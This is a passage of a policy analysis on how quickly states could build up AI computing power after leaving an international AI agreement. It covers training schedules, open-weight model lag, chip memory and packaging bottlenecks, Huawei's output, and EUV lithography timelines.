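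Poor software further reduces the value of China's chip stock. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designs supply about half of the computing power inside the country. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for them as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Developers can still train on these chips, at some extra cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips are good enough for a large training run, though not necessarily for one at the frontier.

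### How a training run uses up the horizon

A state cannot spend all six months training. It first has to clear the chips of other work, connect them and check that the training software runs properly. Afterwards it has to refine and test the model. If preparation takes $p$ months and the final work takes $q$, the time left for the main run is

$$r = h - p - q.$$

With one month for each, a six-month horizon leaves four months for the main run, and a three-month horizon leaves one. Halving the six-month horizon therefore cuts the main run by three quarters, and doubling it to a year makes the run two and a half times as long.

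This also reduces the value of chips that arrive late. A data centre that opened after four months would miss the first three months of the four-month main run, and engineers might decide that adding it for the last month was not worth the disruption. They could instead use it for the final refinement or to run the finished model.

A state with any large data centre can still break some treaty limits on training almost at once, and the months available determine how far it exceeds them. The chips at Horinger can perform about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ 8-bit operations per second in theory. If a training run achieved a fifth of that, it would pass the limit of $10^{24}$ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than nine hours. In four months, it would reach about $3 \times 10^{26}$, and a run on Colossus 2 would reach 14 times as much.

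Given this short schedule, Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement. He wants members to have time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a large run and is starting to build. Four months is fairly short by the standards of international law, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements whose notice periods earlier researchers had compared.

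### Starting from an existing model

The comparison so far assumes that the state trains a model from scratch, but it would probably start from an existing one. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download.

These models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap wider.

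Three months is at the low end of estimates of how far open models lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not.

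Even a ten-month gap between models is much smaller than the hardware gap. Horinger is about two years behind the largest American sites, while the best Chinese model is a few months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, and probably also by using better algorithms and learning from the outputs of closed models. The size of a country's data centres is therefore a poor predictor of how good its models are at a given moment.

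How much computing a state saves by starting from an existing model depends on its goal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a model three months behind the frontier was trained with about 70% as much computing as the best one. If a state could continue that model's training, it would need only the other 30% to catch up. The table applies the same calculation to other starting points and to a more ambitious goal, a model trained with 4.1 times as much computing as today's best.

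| Starting model | Training already done, if the goal is to match today's best model | Training already done, if the goal is one year's growth beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Open weights, ten months behind | 31% | 8% |
| Open weights, three months behind | 70% | 17% |
| Weights of today's best model | 100% | 24% |

These percentages are rough. Developers often train a larger model from scratch instead of continuing from a smaller one, which would make the old weights less useful. But much recent progress has come from better methods, and a state that knew them might improve an old model with less compute than the table implies. Even fairly large errors would not eliminate the contrast between the columns.

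The claim about installed chips therefore fails when a state has strong weights and aims no higher than today's frontier. A state that starts with the best weights has already reached that goal, and additional chips only let it run more copies. The same is nearly true of a state that starts with good open weights and needs a modest improvement. Weights matter even more to a state with few chips, since it could not train such a model from scratch in six months.

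The claim also holds for a state that wants to go well beyond the frontier. Even the best existing weights would save it only about a quarter of the training, and it would have to do the rest on chips it already had. Chips also limit how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters a great deal if the state wants AI agents to do research or write software on a large scale.

Open weights raise every state's capability more than they change the gaps between states, because every state can download the same files. Retained or stolen weights can give one state an advantage over others. If an agreement stopped training but left existing models in use, the countries with the leading laboratories would keep their best models, including any they had never released. Another state could close that gap much faster by stealing those models than by building its own. Requiring developers to delete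 their models would not easily remove the advantage, because a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

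## What limits chip output over the next two or three years?

Over two or three years, a state can add many chips to its initial stock, but they have to come from plants that already exist or are nearly finished, because new ones take longer to build and equip. Existing plants also take months to increase the supply of finished chips. In its study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months between a factory starting work on a memory wafer and a finished AI chip coming out. If installation takes another three months, and a factory doubles its intake of wafers on the first day of a breakout, the state could start using the extra chips eight months later.

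### How manufacturers make an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Its logic dies do the arithmetic. A factory prints many copies of a die on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. The most advanced AI chips now use a "3-nanometre" process. The number labels a generation of technology, and lower numbers mean more transistors in the same area. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic dies. Each stack consists of several layers of DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers also use. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a thin slice of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that carry data between them.

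Few companies can do any of this at scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC of Taiwan makes their logic wafers and packages their chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply their HBM.

Every chip needs all the parts, so the scarcest part caps output. If a designer has $D$ working logic dies and $M$ memory stacks, each chip needs $d$ dies and $m$ stacks, and the packaging plants can assemble $P$ chips, the number of finished chips is

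$$N = \min\left(\frac{D}{d}, \frac{M}{m}, P\right).$$

Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With 2 million working dies, 6 million stacks and unlimited packaging, Nvidia could finish 750,000 chips and would have a quarter of its dies left over, so more dies would not increase output. Designers can change this ratio of dies to memory, and Nvidia is considering much less memory for its next flagship chip because HBM is so scarce.

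The yield, or share of dies that work, falls steeply with die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would have a 12% yield on an 800-square-millimetre AI chip. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the flaw density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

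The scarcest input to chip production has changed repeatedly. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the limit in 2025. Logic was less of a problem because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers.

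### The 2026 shortage

Power for data centres was the most common limit on American AI companies in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, but chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. Much of the evidence comes from executives such as TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, who said in January 2026 that the bottleneck was his company's wafers, not electricity. CNAS also points to the rental price of an H100, which is higher than it was several years ago even though older chips normally get cheaper. The higher price shows that computing is scarce, but a shortage of data centres with power would raise it too.

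Factory records are better evidence that chips are the problem. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. TSMC can't install more machines because it has no spare clean rooms (dust-free production halls). TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because earlier booms had left the industry with idle factories.

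The shortage is lasting longer than TSMC expected. In April 2026 Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC said it had checked its customers' finances, building sites and power supply and still found more demand than it could meet. But Yicai, a Chinese business newspaper, reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

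A state in a hurry could divert wafers from other products to AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Diverting the rest to AI would therefore raise AI's supply of 3-nanometre wafers by about two thirds in 2026 but only by about a sixth in 2027.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would make about 100,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 300,000 of Google's TPUv7. Moving 25% would make 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs. The 700,000 Rubins would add 12% to the number of chips Nvidia sells this year. The 1.5 million TPUs would provide about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the world's 2026 output.

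Those 700,000 Rubins would also need memory, and at 288 gigabytes each they would take about 5% of this year's HBM. Memory makers could supply it by converting lines that make ordinary DRAM. A 10% fall in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free 11 billion gigabits of DRAM, about 3% of demand. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would make at most 3.7 billion gigabits of HBM, or a tenth of this year's demand. However, memory makers have probably already planned for a fall of 10 to 15%, and ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns them about as much as HBM. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

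Packaging capacity is easier to find. TSMC's lines are still busy, but other firms can do the work. Nvidia turned to Amkor, an American packaging company, to package chips meant for China, and Amazon and Google are starting to use Intel's packaging technology.

Because of these limits, the recent growth in chip output may not continue. TSMC's total capacity has grown by less than 10% a year, so AI chip designers expanded much faster partly by using better designs and partly by displacing other customers. Few customers will be left to displace on the 3-nanometre lines after 2027. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October earnings call. Larger increases depend on new plants. If growth slows, new chips will take longer to overtake installed ones than the nine-month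 doubling implies.

### What plants on American soil can make

The shortage matters under open supply, when American firms can buy whatever factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce. Under cut-off supply, the United States would have to use domestic plants, which cannot yet carry out every stage of making leading AI chips in large quantities.

Logic is the strongest part. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for Blackwell. Rubin and the TPUv7 need the 3-nanometre process. TSMC has finished building a second Arizona plant for that process and is installing the machines, with production due in the third quarter of 2027. An embargo that began before then might leave the plant incomplete. Intel also makes advanced logic in Arizona, but redesigning a chip meant for TSMC's process so that Intel can make it typically takes a year or more.

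Memory is the weakest part of the American chip supply chain. Micron is the only American company among the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it has made its HBM mostly in Japan and Taiwan. A cut-off United States could therefore have plenty of logic dies but almost no memory to pair with them once its HBM stocks ran out. Intel can do some advanced packaging in New Mexico, but that is of little use without memory.

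A complete cut-off would reduce the United States' computing by a larger share than a similar embargo would reduce China's. At the world's ratio of stock to output, new chips supply 64% of the computing in a two-year breakout, and the United States would lose most of that, while China would keep its own factories running. Even so, the United States would start with more than ten times as many installed chips as China (roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, against 3 million), so it would still have far more computing power two years later.

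### Huawei's output in 2026

SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes a growing share of Huawei's logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

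Epoch AI reached its total by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source and working out how many chips that memory would supply.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC |
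| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only about a sixth of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half use a slower kind of memory similar to that in phones, so the 950PR can move data to and from its memory at half the rate of the older 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads its input, when this rate matters less, and keeps HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

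A separate estimate is similar. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million in a deliberately aggressive case. Those chips would have under 3% and about 4% of Nvidia's computing power, respectively.

But forecasts of Chinese output have been too low before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, the same figure McGuire used as an aggressive case.

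Stockpiled foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. TSMC made nearly 3 million dies that reached Huawei illicitly in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI thinks the stockpiled HBM was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. An agreement that counted finished chips but ignored stockpiled HBM could therefore miss a year or more of Huawei's production.

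### How China's bottleneck moves by 2028

Epoch AI estimates that once this stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. The estimate starts from SemiAnalysis figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month: 5,000 in late 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and adds the five-month production delay, which together reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. It also assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by 2028 as Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers compete for it.

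Nvidia's lead in total output equals its lead in usable memory multiplied by its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory. The table gives both leads for chips with HBM and, for Huawei, counts only supply from Chinese makers.

| Nvidia's output divided by Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | About 200 | About 100 |
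| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

The overall gap narrows because Chinese memory makers expand quickly from a very low base. Huawei's chips meanwhile fall further behind. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area, and Nvidia is also moving to larger packages. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, memory accounts for about 80% of the gap in 2026 and just over half in 2028.

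Memory could still limit Huawei's chip output in 2028, although Epoch AI describes this as a shift in Huawei's constraint from memory to performance. Epoch AI assumes in its model that memory limits the number of chips throughout, so 1% more HBM still means 1% more chips. Huawei could try to raise performance instead by putting more logic next to each gigabyte of memory, but that would require more wafers from SMIC, which might then become the limit. The 2026 estimate already requires more than 2 million working dies for the Ascend 950s, and a year earlier SMIC's reported yields were below 50%, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

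A large smuggling operation would relieve the memory shortage, but Huawei's output would still be far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. This estimate assumes that SMIC and the packaging plants could keep up.

Huawei could also keep making chips without HBM. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028 would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents to the 1 million it could make with Chinese HBM. That increase of nearly 40% would be useful if China were cut off, but it would bring Huawei to only about 1.4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans do not include such chips after this generation, but a severe memory shortage could change that.

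### Is China doing better than these figures imply?

Chinese developers are putting Huawei's new chips to practical use. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. DeepSeek's live service uses this code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's figures for the Ascend 950DT. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens (word fragments), the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at 138 tokens a second.

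DeepSeek also reports that each chip reads 930,000 tokens of input a second, or 26,000 excluding the 97% of input that the system had already processed and stored. The results are still good, but they are for running a finished model. Training is harder, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), who tested the Ascend 950PR for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call the surrounding software and tools already mature. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Their view reflects more recent work by DeepSeek, but better software only increases what each chip can do, and Huawei would still have too few chips.

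H100-equivalents cannot settle this disagreement because they count only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. Software alone can greatly change a chip's actual output. SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip on an Nvidia rack with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% based on its specifications, so H100-equivalents overstate its performance by about a quarter.

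For other work, the count understates what Huawei's chips can do. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and by that measure Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also links 384 chips in one fast network, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, and plans systems of 8,192. Large networks can compensate for weak chips when a developer spreads a model across many chips. In the largest systems, though, distant chips share congested links, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows them down.

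Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The 960DT will raise total output only if it does more computing per gigabyte of memory or the supply of HBM increases. CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of DRAM, but its announcement was about low-power memory, so it helps designs like the 950PR more than the 950DT.

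Recent news about HBM is less encouraging for China. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% within two months because of the shortage. A card now costs more than $37,000, while Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the supplier of its own HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high. Without those chips, Huawei's output for the year would be about 14% lower, but a delay at CXMT would matter more if a breakout began in 2027 and depended on Chinese memory.

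### Legal chip sales to China

Imports could easily exceed Huawei's production if both governments allowed them. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. That would be more than three times Huawei's output this year and, by McGuire's estimate, more than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Actual sales have been far smaller. The United States relaxed its licensing rules for the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American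 licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia has now stopped these shipments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's interim chief executive as saying in November that it had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, but Beijing has been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, which is plausible given Nvidia's low sales.

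Nvidia's reported sales also may be too low to account for the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 100,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each, and few had arrived before July. Nvidia may not have booked all the sales yet, other traders may have supplied some of the chips, or the reported number may be too high. If the warehouses hold only 100,000, those chips would add less than 3% to the work China's chips could do in a six-month breakout from January 2027, compared with 16% for the full 600,000.

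H200 sales to China could not return to a high level immediately, even if both governments wanted them to. H200s use scarce wafers, memory and packaging, and in March 2026 Nvidia moved capacity at TSMC from H200s to Rubin chips for American customers. In an open breakout, Washington would probably ban sales, so legal imports would help China mainly by adding to the stock of chips it had when the breakout began.

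## How long does it take to add chip plants and lithography machines?

Once TSMC has few customers left to displace from its advanced lines, AI chip output can keep growing quickly only if chipmakers build new plants. CNAS estimates that a plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives two to three years in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview. He points out that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

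### From decision to full output

A chipmaker first has to find a site with enough power and water and obtain permits. A government can waive the permits to save time, but building the clean room is harder to speed up. CNAS says a main reason chip production responds slowly to demand is that clean rooms take years to build.

The chipmaker has to order its machines long before the building is ready. The most complex ones come from ASML, a Dutch company that assembles each machine at its factory, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and rebuilds and tests it there. Patel says this takes many months.

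A plant with all its machines running can still produce mostly defective chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a 2025 report by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites estimates that only 5 to 20% of Huawei's AI chips worked, compared with a likely 60 to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. At a yield of 12.5%, a plant needs almost five times as many wafers per working chip as it does at 60%.

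TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production. The company announced it in May 2020, started building in 2021 and began volume production at the end of 2024. It announced the second in December 2022 and expects production in the third quarter of 2027, which would be slightly slower. TSMC had money and a manufacturing process that already worked in Taiwan, so a less experienced company would probably need longer. TSMC plans four more plants in Arizona, and CNAS reports that customers had booked all the output of the site's fourth plant before construction began.

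The lead time $L$ of a new plant also includes the roughly eight months it takes to turn a wafer into an installed chip. If the plant then supplies $F$ chips a year at a steady rate, those chips will have done

$$\frac{F(h-L)^2}{2}$$

chip-years of work by horizon $h$. The square makes a late plant nearly worthless. Suppose one state builds a fab in two years and another needs four, so that their lead times are two years eight months and four years eight months. In a five-year breakout, the faster state's fab contributes 49 times as much computing as the slower state's. In a ten-year breakout, it contributes less than twice as much. Inspectors worried about a five-year breakout should therefore pay close attention to clean rooms that are already under construction when it starts.

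### How many machines does a gigawatt of chips need?

Chipmakers build a wafer's circuits in layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines light onto it in the pattern of a mask, a kind of stencil. Patel counts about 70 layers on a 3-nanometre wafer, and 20 of them need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and each costs $300 million to $400 million.

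Patel used these figures to work out how many machines the AI industry needs. Enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre take about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. The 3-nanometre wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV exposures. Patel puts the total at 2 million, which implies about five exposures for each of the other wafers. He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so the number of machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips in a year is

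$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} \approx 3.4.$$

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines and that ASML will make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That adds up to about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week, which is about a quarter of that output.

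ASML's output limits how many EUV machines chipmakers can buy. Each machine has about 18 extremely precise mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes with probably fewer than a thousand specialists, and ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. Price is unlikely to hold buyers back, since the three and a half machines that make chips for a data centre costing about $50 billion cost about $1.2 billion. Patel concludes that EUV machines will be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

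ASML has since raised its plans faster than Patel thought possible. In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 of its standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), from July, gives about 65 for 2026, 85 for 2027 and a possible 110 for 2028. At 110, ASML would reach Patel's figure for 2030 two years early, using only its existing clean rooms. In October, the company said that even this would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to make more, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). It had begun building a second large campus in September.

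The new plans add little to the number of machines in use by 2030, because most of the extra machines arrive late. Each machine's speed matters much more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times the speed Patel used. The table repeats his calculation at both speeds, starting from 275 machines and assuming that none retire and all make AI chips.

| Assumption about ASML's output | Machines by the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year at 75 wafers an hour | Gigawatts a year at 230 wafers an hour |
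|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 210 | 630 |
| 110 machines a year from 2028 | 755 | 220 | 680 |
| 110 in 2028, then 30% growth a year | 865 | 260 | 780 |

The true figure is probably between the last two columns. ASML's rating is for favourable conditions, difficult layers need longer exposures, and older machines are slower. But Patel said he left out speed improvements for simplicity, and these are large. ASML's next model should reach 260 wafers an hour in about 2028, and the company expects 330 by 2031. Because newer machines are faster, the 30% increase in shipments planned for 2027 means that year's machines will add about 45% more wafer capacity than this year's.

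EUV supply therefore sets a looser cap than 200 gigawatts. Even that figure, Patel's ceiling, is about ten times the 20 gigawatts he estimates American data centres will add in 2026. AI would reach the cap sooner if phones, computers and ordinary servers kept using most of the machines' output. With a quarter of the exposures, AI would get about 50 gigawatts a year at Patel's speed and 160 at ASML's rated speed.

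A state planning a breakout would have trouble getting more lithography machines even if it were free to buy them. By July ASML had orders for nearly all the EUV machines it could make in 2027, and some customers now want to order for 2029 and 2030. The state could buy chips from plants that already had machines on order, or pressure such plants on its own territory to make AI chips. A state cut off from supply would get no new EUV machines unless it could build them itself.

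### What China can do with older machines

Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so its best plants use older immersion lithography machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water to sharpen the pattern. These machines can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure. Chipmakers can reach 7 nanometres by splitting a layer's pattern across several exposures, but every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others.

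Epoch AI expects this method to keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 to 7 nanometres through the end of the decade. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors than its current one into the same area. The IFP report estimated that in 2025 the United States and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as much advanced logic as China, even before counting the lower yields in Chinese plants.

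China still depends on imports for these older machines. According to Patel, all its 7- and 14-nanometre production uses ASML equipment. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales in 2026, or roughly €9 billion, though most of the recent increase is for less advanced chips. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines from 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and perhaps 220 in 2028. China could buy many of these machines unless export rules change. An embargo would stop new deliveries but leave China with the machines already installed, so purchases made while an agreement still held would raise its output years later.

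Chinese companies are beginning to make their own immersion machines. By July 2026 a Shanghai company had delivered its first five, and a chip plant was testing them at 28 nanometres, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, were due to get the first machines in 2026. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published a month earlier, put commercial-scale production of Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s.

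Five machines in testing make the mid-2030s forecast for commercial scale look too late, though they do not refute it. Patel is sure that China will make immersion machines without foreign parts by 2030, and guesses, in what he calls "a shot in the dark", that it could build about 100 a year by then. China would have to double its output every year from five in 2026 to reach that rate.

### When could China make EUV machines?

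Engineers in China have built a prototype EUV lithography machine, partly from old ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). They finished it in early 2025, and it takes up most of a factory floor, according to Asia Times. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers. As of the December 2025 investigation, the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

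The EUV light is still weak. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that a group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. All else equal, a machine with that source would expose wafers about a sixth as fast. A second group, led by a former ASML employee, converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, below the roughly 5.5% that a commercial machine needs.

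Published dates for success range over a decade, partly because they refer to different milestones.

| Source | Expected milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, reported by TrendForce | First working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project, reported by TrendForce | First working chips | 2030 |
| Patel | Working machines, but few of them | 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Domestic advanced lithography | After 2030 |
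| AI Futures Project | Commercial-scale production | Late 2030s |

ASML's history helps reconcile these dates. According to IO+, the company first demonstrated EUV in 2001 and had commercial machines in 2019. Patel says it had EUV working to some degree in the early 2010s and then needed five to seven years to get it into mass production. If China makes its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and then takes the same five to seven years, mass production would begin between 2033 and 2037. The optimists' dates could therefore be right for the first chips and the sceptics' dates nearly right for useful quantities.

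China could move faster than ASML did because its engineers know that the method works and can study finished machines, or more slowly because it has to replace suppliers such as Zeiss. One analyst compares its present technology with ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. If that comparison is right, China would have commercial machines around 2040 at ASML's pace. Chinese officials and companies have been talking up their progress this autumn, but Jo (2026) remains sceptical in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

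For a breakout that starts in January 2027, Chinese EUV machines are very unlikely to matter within five years. They could add some chip output within ten, but only if the project goes well, because chipmakers would also have to install the machines and learn to get good yields from them.

### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei plans to work around the lack of EUV machines by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to use two layers of 5-nanometre-class logic to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre chip. The transistors would not get smaller. Stacking also shortens some wires, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

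Huawei's chip-stacking technique, LogicFolding, already works in phones. Huawei says its first partly folded phone chip, released in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter, and Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, on a much finer process.

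Yield is a serious obstacle, because both dies in a pair have to work. At the flaw density in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of the pairs of small phone dies would work, but only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing dies before joining them. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that join whole wafers, and these pair some good dies with bad ones. Export controls do not cover most of the joining equipment, so Huawei can at least buy the machines it needs to practise.

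Stacking would help a breakout less than the comparison with 1.4 nanometres implies. A chip with two layers of logic uses twice as much logic silicon, so if SMIC's wafers are the scarce input, Huawei would get better chips but fewer of them. Total computing power would rise only to the extent that shorter wires made each transistor more useful. Stacking is more valuable if high-bandwidth memory is scarce, as it is now, because Huawei could put more computing power next to each gigabyte of memory.

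### Toolmaking over five to ten years

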